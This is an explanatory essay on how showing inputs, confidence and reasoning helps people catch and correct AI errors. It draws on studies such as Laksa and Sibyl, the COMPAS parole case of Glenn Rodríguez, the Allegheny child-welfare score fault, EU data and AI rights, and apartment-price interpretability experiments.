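# Helping people catch and correct AI errors: showing inputs, certainty and reasoning

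## What users are shown and how error detection is measured

In AI design, transparency means showing people what a system used and how it reached an output. An interface may list the input data, attach a confidence score or give reasons, and some also let people change what they find wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, traces the practice to programs of the 1970s and 1980s that displayed their rules in words.

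Such displays are partly meant to help people catch the system's mistakes, and lawmakers have begun to rely on people to do this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that calls for oversight seldom specify what the overseer should do, and that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for harm they have no means of preventing.

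### One wrong output, several possible faults

Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, built Laksa, a phone app that shows friends and coworkers whether the phone's owner is free to take a call. It decides this by applying rules to six facts: where the owner is, how she is moving, what the microphone picks up, the ringer setting, the calendar and who is asking. In one test scene, a participant was squatting to find a book on the lowest shelf of a library when a coworker called. Laksa had listed her as available because it had mistakenly placed her in her nearby office.

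The researchers planted this mistake, so we know it came from a wrong input to a sound rule. But the phone could have rung for other reasons. The rules might have treated people in libraries as free to talk. (In a model that learns from data, the equivalent of a bad rule is a bad weight, which gives some feature too much or too little importance.) Or the case might have been unlike the training data. Laksa's motion classifier had learned from recordings of activities such as sitting, walking and cycling, and for the squatting participant it gave 67% standing and 33% cycling. A language model doing the same job could have had the right place and the right rule but made a reasoning error, such as miscounting the hours until a meeting ends. These faults need different repairs, and rewriting the rules when the location was wrong makes things worse.

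Laksa let users ask eight types of question about an output, plus a ninth about the meaning of terms. Lim and Dey's observations make it fairly clear which faults most of the questions correspond to, though they did not sort the questions by fault themselves.

| Question | What the user sees | Fault a user can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| What | The current output ("available") | Only that something is wrong, and only if the user knows the truth |
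| Inputs | The facts behind the output ("place: office") | A wrong input |
| Why | The conditions or weights that led to this output | A bad rule or weight; a reasoning slip, if the steps on display are the real ones |
| Why not | What ruled out the output the user expected | A wrong input or a bad threshold |
| How to | The conditions that lead to a given output in general | A bad or missing rule |
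| What if | The output for inputs that the user changes | Whether the input or the rule is to blame |
| Outputs | Every output the system can give | A missing category, and so a case unlike the training data |
| Certainty | The system's estimate that it is right | A borderline or unfamiliar case, if the estimate drops |

A "why not" question asks for a contrastive explanation of why the system gave this answer rather than a named alternative. This question was efficient in the library case. Three participants who had noticed the wrong place asked why it was not "library" and got a map that showed their estimated position outside the library's zone. Another participant asked "what if", set the place to library and the ringer to silent, and got the correct status. This suggested that the error came from the sensing rather than the rules, though it was not a clean test because the participant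 changed two inputs at once.

Other participants had the same tools but did not find the error. One ran the "what if" test but forgot to change the place from office. Another opened "how to", saw "place = library" among the conditions for the status she expected, and took it for the app's current reading of her location. People can therefore miss a fault even when the right information is on the screen. The 12 participants worked through staged scenes with a researcher beside them, so the study does not show how often such mistakes happen.

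Some participants liked the certainty display best because it was a single number. But in another scene, the app misclassified a friend's conversation as music with 93% certainty, and a participant accepted the error because the figure was above 90. A certainty display is only as useful as its calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Most participants looked at only one to three of the features behind the motion and sound readings, and several complained about availability explanations that listed up to nine reasons.

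### Scrutability: being able to change what one finds

An explanation can help a user find a fault without letting her correct it. Scrutability means that a user can both inspect and change what a system has recorded or inferred, and how it uses that information. The idea owes much to Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, and her work on user models, the records of interests, knowledge and preferences that a program keeps to adapt to one person. Her paper *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994) describes a text-editor coach and a film adviser whose users could open their own models and check whether they were correct.

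Kay (2001) gives the reasoning in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, using the example of Jane, who wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper has picked a story related to Flipper films. Perhaps she once rated several such films highly, or an online shop passed on her orders. Kay's group stored each item in the user model with its sources and how the program had interpreted them, so that Jane could trace the inference back to the evidence. The preference alone might look odd but harmless, whereas the list of sources would let Jane notice that the orders were for her niece. Kay's strongest argument, though, was about control: people who know that a screen has been adapted to them should be able to find out how, and to change it.

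Later writers have used related terms such as explainability and scrutability loosely, but *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021), which drew on 222 papers, found a usable difference between them. In work on explainability, users receive information from the system, while in work on scrutability they can access and control the user model, which takes real effort.

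Users may not make the effort to check a system's choices. *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2002) describes a teaching website that included or left out passages according to a student's profile, which the student could change at any time. A follow-up paper, *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, reports that 113 students registered for an early version. Only 29% of them explored the adaptation at all, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what the site had included or left out. The designers rebuilt the explanations twice and tried the third version on five people. Four could change the profile when asked, but three of the five needed help to find the link that opened the explanation.

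Language models have made such profiles easier to read because they can write them in plain sentences. A user can then delete a wrong inference, such as a dislike of some film genre, as *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes. But the deletion may change only the profile's text and not the recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026) addresses how an edit can carry through an existing recommender, from the choice of candidate items to their ranking and final placement.

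### Who can see a fault, and who can repair it

Three kinds of people are involved when the phone rings in the library. The owner is affected by the error, and she knows for certain that she was there. Her coworker uses the app to decide whether to call. He sees "available" but has no independent knowledge of where she is. The developers can improve the positioning for everyone, but they don't know it failed that afternoon.

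People affected by a decision are often best placed to spot a false statement about themselves, but what they can see depends largely on what others must disclose. Kay cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to their data in intelligible form, along with any available information on its source. They may still be unable to see how a decision was calculated. Mueller and colleagues note that some algorithms behind loans, hiring and prison sentences are legally secret, which makes their biases hard for outsiders to identify. Affected people can usually change only the record, and they must ask someone else to correct it.

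People who use a system to help them make decisions see its output and any inputs, reasons and certainty its designers chose to display. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist whose software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. She can compare the marks with the scan itself and overrule the software for that patient. She can also report a recurring mistake, but she cannot stop the software from making it again.

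Technical experts can inspect the model, its training data and its performance over thousands of cases, and they can retrain or redesign it. Aggregate figures are good for finding uneven treatment of groups or drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but poor for finding one patient's mislabelled scan. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat communication between the people who overrule single outputs and the people who maintain the model as part of the oversight system. They also insist that spotting a problem is a separate requirement from having the authority, skill and time to act on it.

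### Counting caught errors and false alarms

To judge whether a display helps, researchers need to measure separately how people respond to right and wrong outputs. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs they flag.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong. A user overrides 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. The user over-relied on the AI in the 8 wrong answers they accepted and under-relied on it in the 8 right answers they overrode. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, so the user ends up with 72 + 12 = 84 correct answers, compared with 80 for the AI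 alone.

A comparison with three other imaginary users of the same AI shows that no single figure can replace the two rates.

| User | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 60% | 10% | 80% | 84% |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 20% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Overrides only 4 glaring errors | 20% | 0% | 96% | 84% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

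The first two users agree with the AI equally often, although one of them is guessing. The first and third are equally accurate, but the third misses 16 errors, compared with 8 for the first. If a missed error does far more harm than a needless check, as it may in medicine, the first user's results are better than the third's.

The value of a given detection rate and false-alarm rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate is e, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, final accuracy is (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d, and the user improves on the AI only when e·d is larger than (1 − e)·f. When the AI errs in 20% of cases and the user detects 60% of the errors, the user helps as long as the false-alarm rate stays below 15%. If the false-alarm rate is 10% and the AI's error rate falls to 5%, with the user's two rates unchanged (in practice they might shift), the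 user corrects an average of 3 errors per 100 cases but changes 9.5 right answers to wrong ones. This lowers accuracy from 95% to 88.5%.

A display can also raise detection just by making people more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models acting as overseers, separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence an overseer requires before rejecting an output. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the user in the example, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53; for the random one it is zero. If the first user became warier but d′ stayed the same, detection could rise to 80% while false alarms rose to about 24%. Final accuracy would then fall to roughly 76%, below the AI's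 own score. Readers also have to check how each paper defines its terms, because *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm" to mean accepting wrong advice, the reverse of the usage here.

Many experiments ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step design in 20. The design helps separate agreement from reliance, since someone who answered "yes" before seeing the AI's "yes" agreed with it without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures based on the first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake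 at the start. The plain detection rate includes these cases, which matters for error detection because shared mistakes are likely to be the hardest to catch.

Twenty of the 22 studies also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness, and it is tempting to use these as a cheap substitute, since they need no answer key. Raees and Papangelis argue against it. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and a person may trust a system because it agrees with her, or distrust one and have to use it anyway. The user who accepts everything in the table could be perfectly satisfied while catching nothing. (Twenty of the studies relied on lay participants or crowd workers, so their reliance figures need some caution as well when the real users are doctors or judges.)

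The library scene is a small example of how people's ratings of an app can differ from their success at detecting its errors. After participants learned that poor location sensing had caused the call, two judged the app more harshly than before, and three forgave it because they now saw how hard the task was. The two who judged it more harshly included the participant whose "what if" test had pointed to the sensing, while the three who forgave it included the participant who had forgotten to change the place.

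## Risk scores computed from wrong inputs in parole and child welfare

Parole boards and child-protection agencies use scores that depend on recorded facts, and a wrong fact can help keep someone in prison or leave a child without a visit from a social worker. These consequences are more serious than the unwanted phone call that resulted when Laksa placed its user in the wrong building. In New York, a prisoner had to compare information with other prisoners to work out how much one false answer mattered. In Pennsylvania, hotline workers saw a score from 1 to 20 but no explanation of how the county's software had calculated it.

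### A wrong answer on a parole questionnaire

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. By July 2016 he had served about twenty-six years for second-degree murder. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. The parole board refused to release him and said that one significant concern was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, received a letter from him in January 2017 and told his story that year in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence*.

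COMPAS is a commercial program that computes risk scores from a questionnaire. The prisoner answers some of the questions and an evaluator fills in others. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* says there are up to 137 variables, and warns that typing mistakes, missing entries and similar errors are common when people enter data by hand.

New York's version had two inputs about behaviour in prison: the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez knew his own record, so he could see at once that this was wrong.

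Neither Rodríguez nor the parole board could tell how much the wrong answer to question 19 affected his score, because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weights and the formula as trade secrets. If the question carried little weight, correcting the answer would have left his score high, and an official could reasonably have treated his complaint as a waste of time, but if it carried a lot, the score was worthless as a description of him.

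Rodríguez got around this with help from other prisoners, who let him see their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. These comparisons gave Rodríguez roughly the information he could have got in a minute from a "what if" button.

The reassessment is the better evidence of the two, because it compares two scores for the same man. We still can't tell from it what Rodríguez's own score would have been, because the formula may combine question 19 with other answers, in which case his score might have fallen by less. We also know of the other man's result only through Wexler's account. But a seven-point drop is large enough that the answer clearly should have been corrected.

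The comparisons also pointed to a problem with the questionnaire itself. Rodríguez found that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". If one person's impression can outweigh the official record like this, the weight given to the answer looks wrong, as well as the answer itself. Rodríguez could complain about an evaluator's answer, but nobody at the prison could change how much it counted.

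He sent a written complaint to a supervisor, and in September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator agreed with him. She wrote that the answer "should be changed" and that the prison needed to make sure the board did not use the original assessment. No new assessment followed. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score.

This time he told the commissioners that the score did not represent who he was. They questioned him in detail about the crime, until one of them said that he had been sixteen and still had the chance to rebuild his life. The board granted him parole.

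So the board refused him once and released him once on the same wrong score. It is tempting to conclude that the error cost him six months, and it may have done, since the board itself cited the score in July. But the January decision shows that a high score did not settle the matter, and nobody can say how the July hearing would have gone with a low one. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* cites a 2023 report by the Vera Institute of Justice that examined 168 hearing transcripts and found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. Boards evidently refuse people for other reasons too. (The finding does not show that scores are harmless, because a high score could still lower a prisoner's chances even if most applicants have low ones.)

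A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He suspected that the program had counted his being male against him. Since he was male, he was objecting to the weight given to a correct input. This was harder to challenge than a false input, because he could not make his case properly without knowing the weight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated COMPAS as a protected trade secret and refused him access (Chan, 2024). The US Supreme Court asked the government's lawyers for their views and then declined to hear the case, according to the law blog Written Description (2017).

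### A database fault behind a child-welfare score

In Allegheny County, trained staff with access to the underlying records had a chance to catch the error. They work at the county's child-welfare hotline and decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into one score.

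For each child named in a report, two statistical models estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the case carries the label "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

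Some time after the launch, the county found that live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, so a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Because the tool shows only the highest score, an error in a lower score might not change what the worker saw. Suppose two children should have scored 9 and 17. The worker would still see 17 if false zeros lowered the 9 to 4, but would see 9 if they lowered the 17 to 6.

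In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how people treat wrong scores in real work. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The researchers left out reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation, because the workers had no choice to make in those cases. This left 11,802 reports, covering 27,575 records of individual children.

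| Group of reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Recalculated score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |

The workers overrode 43% of the false mandatory labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval, so they did not follow the score blindly. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, including the false ones, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat lower. If we count every override as a flag, the detection rate was 43% and the false-alarm rate was a little under 34%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of at least about 0.24, far below the imaginary user's 1.53 in the earlier example.

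This probably understates the workers' skill, because workers can override a score without thinking it is wrong. A worker may accept that a family is high-risk and still decline to investigate because someone visited last month. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly point out that risk is only one of the things a worker is supposed to weigh.

The results were stronger for scores that were too low. In the 11–15 band, workers investigated families with these scores about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others in the band. This is evidence that the workers had picked out families who needed help. But investigators did not visit the families the workers turned away, so the study does not show how many children the workers missed.

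Workers corrected less for scores that were too high, and outside the top band the researchers saw no clear sign that they corrected for them at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the reverse among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low. Hotline workers may fear missing an endangered child more than they fear an unnecessary visit.

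Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced, and the researchers attribute the rise to the tool. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if the displayed scores caused the rise, it should not have occurred among families whose scores were far too low. Perhaps there were too few of these families for the difference to show up, since most displayed scores were close to correct.

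### What the hotline workers had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the result. The workers had taken the call or could read what the caller had reported. They could also open the county's data system, which held the correct child-welfare history even when the tool was computing with zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

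The tool showed no inputs or reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two possible effects of showing this information. Workers who saw a zero where they knew of several earlier reports might have discovered the fault. But workers might also have relied on a tidy summary instead of opening the original records, and then they would have missed more of the families whose scores were too low. The study has no evidence on which would have happened.

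It also cannot show that the workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. One worker might see a 12, find it oddly low for the family and overrule it. Another might ignore the score and read the file. Their records would be identical, though only the first worker detected an error.

The fault also did not affect families at random, because false zeros make the most difference to families with a recorded history. When two families have the same displayed score and one score is too low, that family will tend to have the longer file and perhaps the more worrying call, so even a worker who never looked at the score would investigate that family more often. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore shows that the score did not stop workers from using other information. This is useful to know given the overreliance people show in laboratory experiments, but the gap does not measure how well people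 spot a bad score.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but it would mean deliberately giving workers wrong scores about real children, which the researchers rightly call unethical. The alternative is to use invented cases, where people may behave differently because no real child is affected.

The county had fixed the database queries by the time the paper appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who joined after the launch, and so never learned to do the job without a score, would do as well. They also praise the county for disclosing the fault, and note that such faults are fairly common but few organisations admit to them.

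### When screeners can see the factors

Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the Allegheny tool, later worked with colleagues to introduce a similar model in Colorado. It used 461 features to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Like the Allegheny tool, it gave a score from 1 to 20. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (*Sibyl*, 2021) spent about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in one Colorado county to learn what they would want to see beside the score.

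The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model, and later gave three teams real past reports along with the model's scores. Teams often disregarded scores that conflicted with their own judgement. One team, asked whether a score had made it reconsider, said no, it was just surprised that the number was so low. Another team looked again at a family's history after an unexpectedly high score. That is the response one would hope for, but it was possible only because the team had the history.

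These sessions led to a display called Sibyl. Its main screen listed the factors in a case and how much each one raised or lowered the score. A "sandbox" let users change up to four factors and see how the score changed. Other screens showed which factors most affected the model's scores overall and what past cases with a given score looked like.

Thirteen screeners then tried Sibyl on up to seven cases each, completing 73 analyses. They called the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of the analyses and the sandbox helpful in 16.4%. None called the general ranking of factors helpful. Zytek and colleagues collected these opinions of the display but did not measure whether Sibyl led to better decisions. They could not have done so with these cases, because the factor values were synthetic and had no real outcomes attached.

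The screeners noticed some oddities. One saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score and could not understand why this would protect a child. Another reported discrepancies between the written report and the tool's information, possibly because the study paired real descriptions with synthetic data. But Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners tried to correct errors in the model's logic. They suggest this was because screeners had too little time, were already analysing each case themselves, and tended to discount the model altogether when they thought it was wrong.

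Discounting the model is a sensible way to handle one family, but it does not help the next family with a missing birth date, because the people who maintain the model never hear about the problem. The sandbox could not help either, since it was only for exploring hypothetical cases.

A display like Sibyl would probably have exposed some of the false zeros in Allegheny. One of Sibyl's examples lists a low number of past reports as a factor that lowers the score. A false zero could have appeared in the same way, and a worker who knew the family would have had a good chance of spotting it. But screeners complained about the long list of factors, and the revised version shows only ten unless the user asks for more. A false zero that removed a moderately important risk factor might not be among those ten.

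The study also included 12 data and social scientists with no experience of child welfare. They reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of them could not understand a case description at all and deferred completely to the model. Both groups had the same screens, so prior knowledge of the work seems to matter a good deal.

### European rights to see the inputs and the logic

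Rodríguez depended on the goodwill of fellow prisoners. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the legal right to do much of what he was trying to do.

Article 15(1) of the GDPR entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 22(3), people can usually also demand human review of such a decision, give their own view and contest the decision.

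For years it was unclear how much information was "meaningful". The main ruling on the question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached this result. It sent her a score indicating very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy.

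An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authority that had to enforce the decision thought the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert proposed that the agency hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

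The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually used to get a result from their data. They must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because most people could not follow either. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

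That suggestion is very close to what Rodríguez worked out. The Court also considered that an organisation's explanation might be untrue. If the agency's actual profiling of CK differed from the favourable score it had sent her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

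These rights to an explanation, however, cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas a parole board or a hotline worker considers a score along with other things. (A separate EU directive governs data in criminal justice, so for prisoners the GDPR is only a rough analogy.) The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. Under Article 86, people can ask the organisation that made a decision about them for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements.

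Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to include instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or override their output.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a large part of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

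| Provision | Whom it helps | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, systems in sensitive areas (Annex III) | People who use or oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, systems under product safety law (Annex I) | People who use or oversee the system | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 |

The National Law Review notes that the areas in Annex III include law enforcement and credit assessment. Article 86 kept the general starting date in Article 113 of the EU AI Act because it is outside the postponed chapter. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and it is hard to see how someone could rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

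The Act will cover high-risk systems that were in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A government agency that already uses a risk score could therefore have almost four more years before these duties apply to it.

### Disclosure against secrecy, gaming and other people's privacy

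The usual argument for secrecy is that companies won't invest in criminal justice software if competitors can copy it. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, has told courts that letting defendants' experts see the source code would allow others to learn the secrets that keep his company solvent.

Wexler replies in Washington Monthly that TrueAllele's competitors manage without such secrecy. Its main rival, STRmix, lets defendants inspect its code under a protective order (a court order that punishes anyone who misuses the information) and claims 54% of the US market. STRmix's developer accepts that leaks are possible, but says the business depends more on training and support than on the code. This example shows that judges should ask for evidence before accepting that disclosure would ruin a company, though a firm whose formula is its only asset has more to lose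 and may not be able to do the same.

Outsiders have also found faults in algorithms after getting access to them. PredPol, a company that forecasts where crimes will occur, published a general description of its algorithm in 2016 after public pressure. Independent researchers rebuilt it and showed that it could send police back to areas already overrepresented in police records, even when crime was spread evenly across a city. In New York, a federal judge ordered the city's medical examiner to give a defendant the source code of its forensic software, and expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

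Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal proceedings. She thinks protective orders, which civil courts already use, protect companies well enough. She admits in her magazine article that these orders can fail, especially when the defendant's expert works for a competitor, but she argues that the accused should not have to bear that risk. This seems right for decisions about someone's liberty.

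Much of the dispute concerns source code, but Rodríguez did not need it. He already had the answers used to compute his score and only needed to know how one of them affected it. Loomis would have needed to know how the program treated sex. A company could disclose both without publishing its formula, though a competitor could eventually reconstruct a simple formula from enough such disclosures.

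The risk of gaming justifies secrecy better in some settings than in others. Wexler concedes that if taxpayers could predict audits, fraudsters would avoid them. COMPAS relies partly on prisoners' own answers, which someone who knew the weights could tailor. But Rodríguez could not have gamed question 19, because his evaluator filled it in, and he could not have altered his official record either. If knowing the weight of the disciplinary record encourages prisoners to stay out of trouble, that is a benefit. Disclosure carries a different risk in child welfare, where the Allegheny models use behavioural health records, and a parent who learned that these could raise the score might avoid treatment.

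Other people's privacy is the most difficult objection to showing inputs in child welfare. The Allegheny score draws on the health, welfare and criminal records of everyone connected with a report, so showing a mother all the inputs could reveal her former partner's medical history. Rodríguez's investigation also depended on private information, but the other prisoners chose to share it.

The European solution of letting a judge or regulator see the protected material works reasonably well for checking whether a company has described its formula truthfully, but less well for checking facts about the people in the file. A judge reading Rodríguez's questionnaire would have had no particular reason to doubt the "yes" to question 19, whereas Rodríguez knew it was false as soon as he saw it. This makes the case for showing people their own inputs, and roughly how much each one counts, much stronger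 than the case for showing them everything.

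## Apartment price experiments on showing how a model works

Glenn Rodríguez needed to know how much one answer counted towards his parole score. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how much each input counts helps people catch a model's mistakes about apartment prices. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In three of them, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting a large mistake than people who couldn't.

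### One price model shown in four ways

The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. Most people also had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used only two of the facts:

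price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model predicted an apartment's price from only its number of bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight features. The researchers gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both versions. With one exception, they picked apartments for which the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, which made four groups. The first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model. Because the predictions were the same, differences between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

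In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each afterwards. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

Ten of the twelve were ordinary. The last two exploited a flaw in the model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-fact formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, whereas the same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000. It is hard to imagine a buyer paying $700,000 for two spare bathrooms. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the formula priced at $1.19 million. It had sold for $649,000. (This was the exception, since the eight-fact version put it about $90,000 lower.)

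| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Worse correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-fact model only; half the people got a warning about odd layouts | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

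### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The short formula was evidently easy to learn. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had been using it gave first estimates unusually close to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen.

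Understanding the model did not make people follow it more closely. In both experiments, people who saw the short formula strayed as far from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments as people who used the eight-fact version with its formula hidden. People would have done better to follow the model, since its predictions were more accurate on average than their adjusted prices. In the first experiment, the group with the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

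Surprisingly, for the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's prediction of $1.5 million than people who could not (p = 0.003), and they did so again in the experiment with scaled-down prices (p < 0.001). For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula made no significant difference in either experiment to how far people moved from the prediction, but in both, people who saw it gave estimates further from the real sale price.

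People without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people who saw the model's bad prediction, even when its formula was hidden. On ordinary apartments, people without a model did worse. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

These results don't give a detection rate in the sense used earlier, because the researchers measured corrections in dollars. Someone who took $300,000 off the price may have noticed the bathrooms or just thought that $1.5 million seemed high.

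### Overload and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why showing people a model's formula might make a large error harder to notice. The first is information overload, since people occupied with the weights on the screen may fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The second is another kind of anchoring. In the first two experiments, each person's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who knew the formula could work out the inflated price and then anchor on it. Those who didn't know it tended to guess lower than the model's actual prediction, because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout, so the number on their screen was more sensible.

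The third experiment fits this account. People estimated all twelve prices before anyone mentioned a model, and later saw their own first estimate beside the prediction. The visible formula no longer made their corrections worse. This experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, divided by the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the hidden eight-fact model. Relabelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

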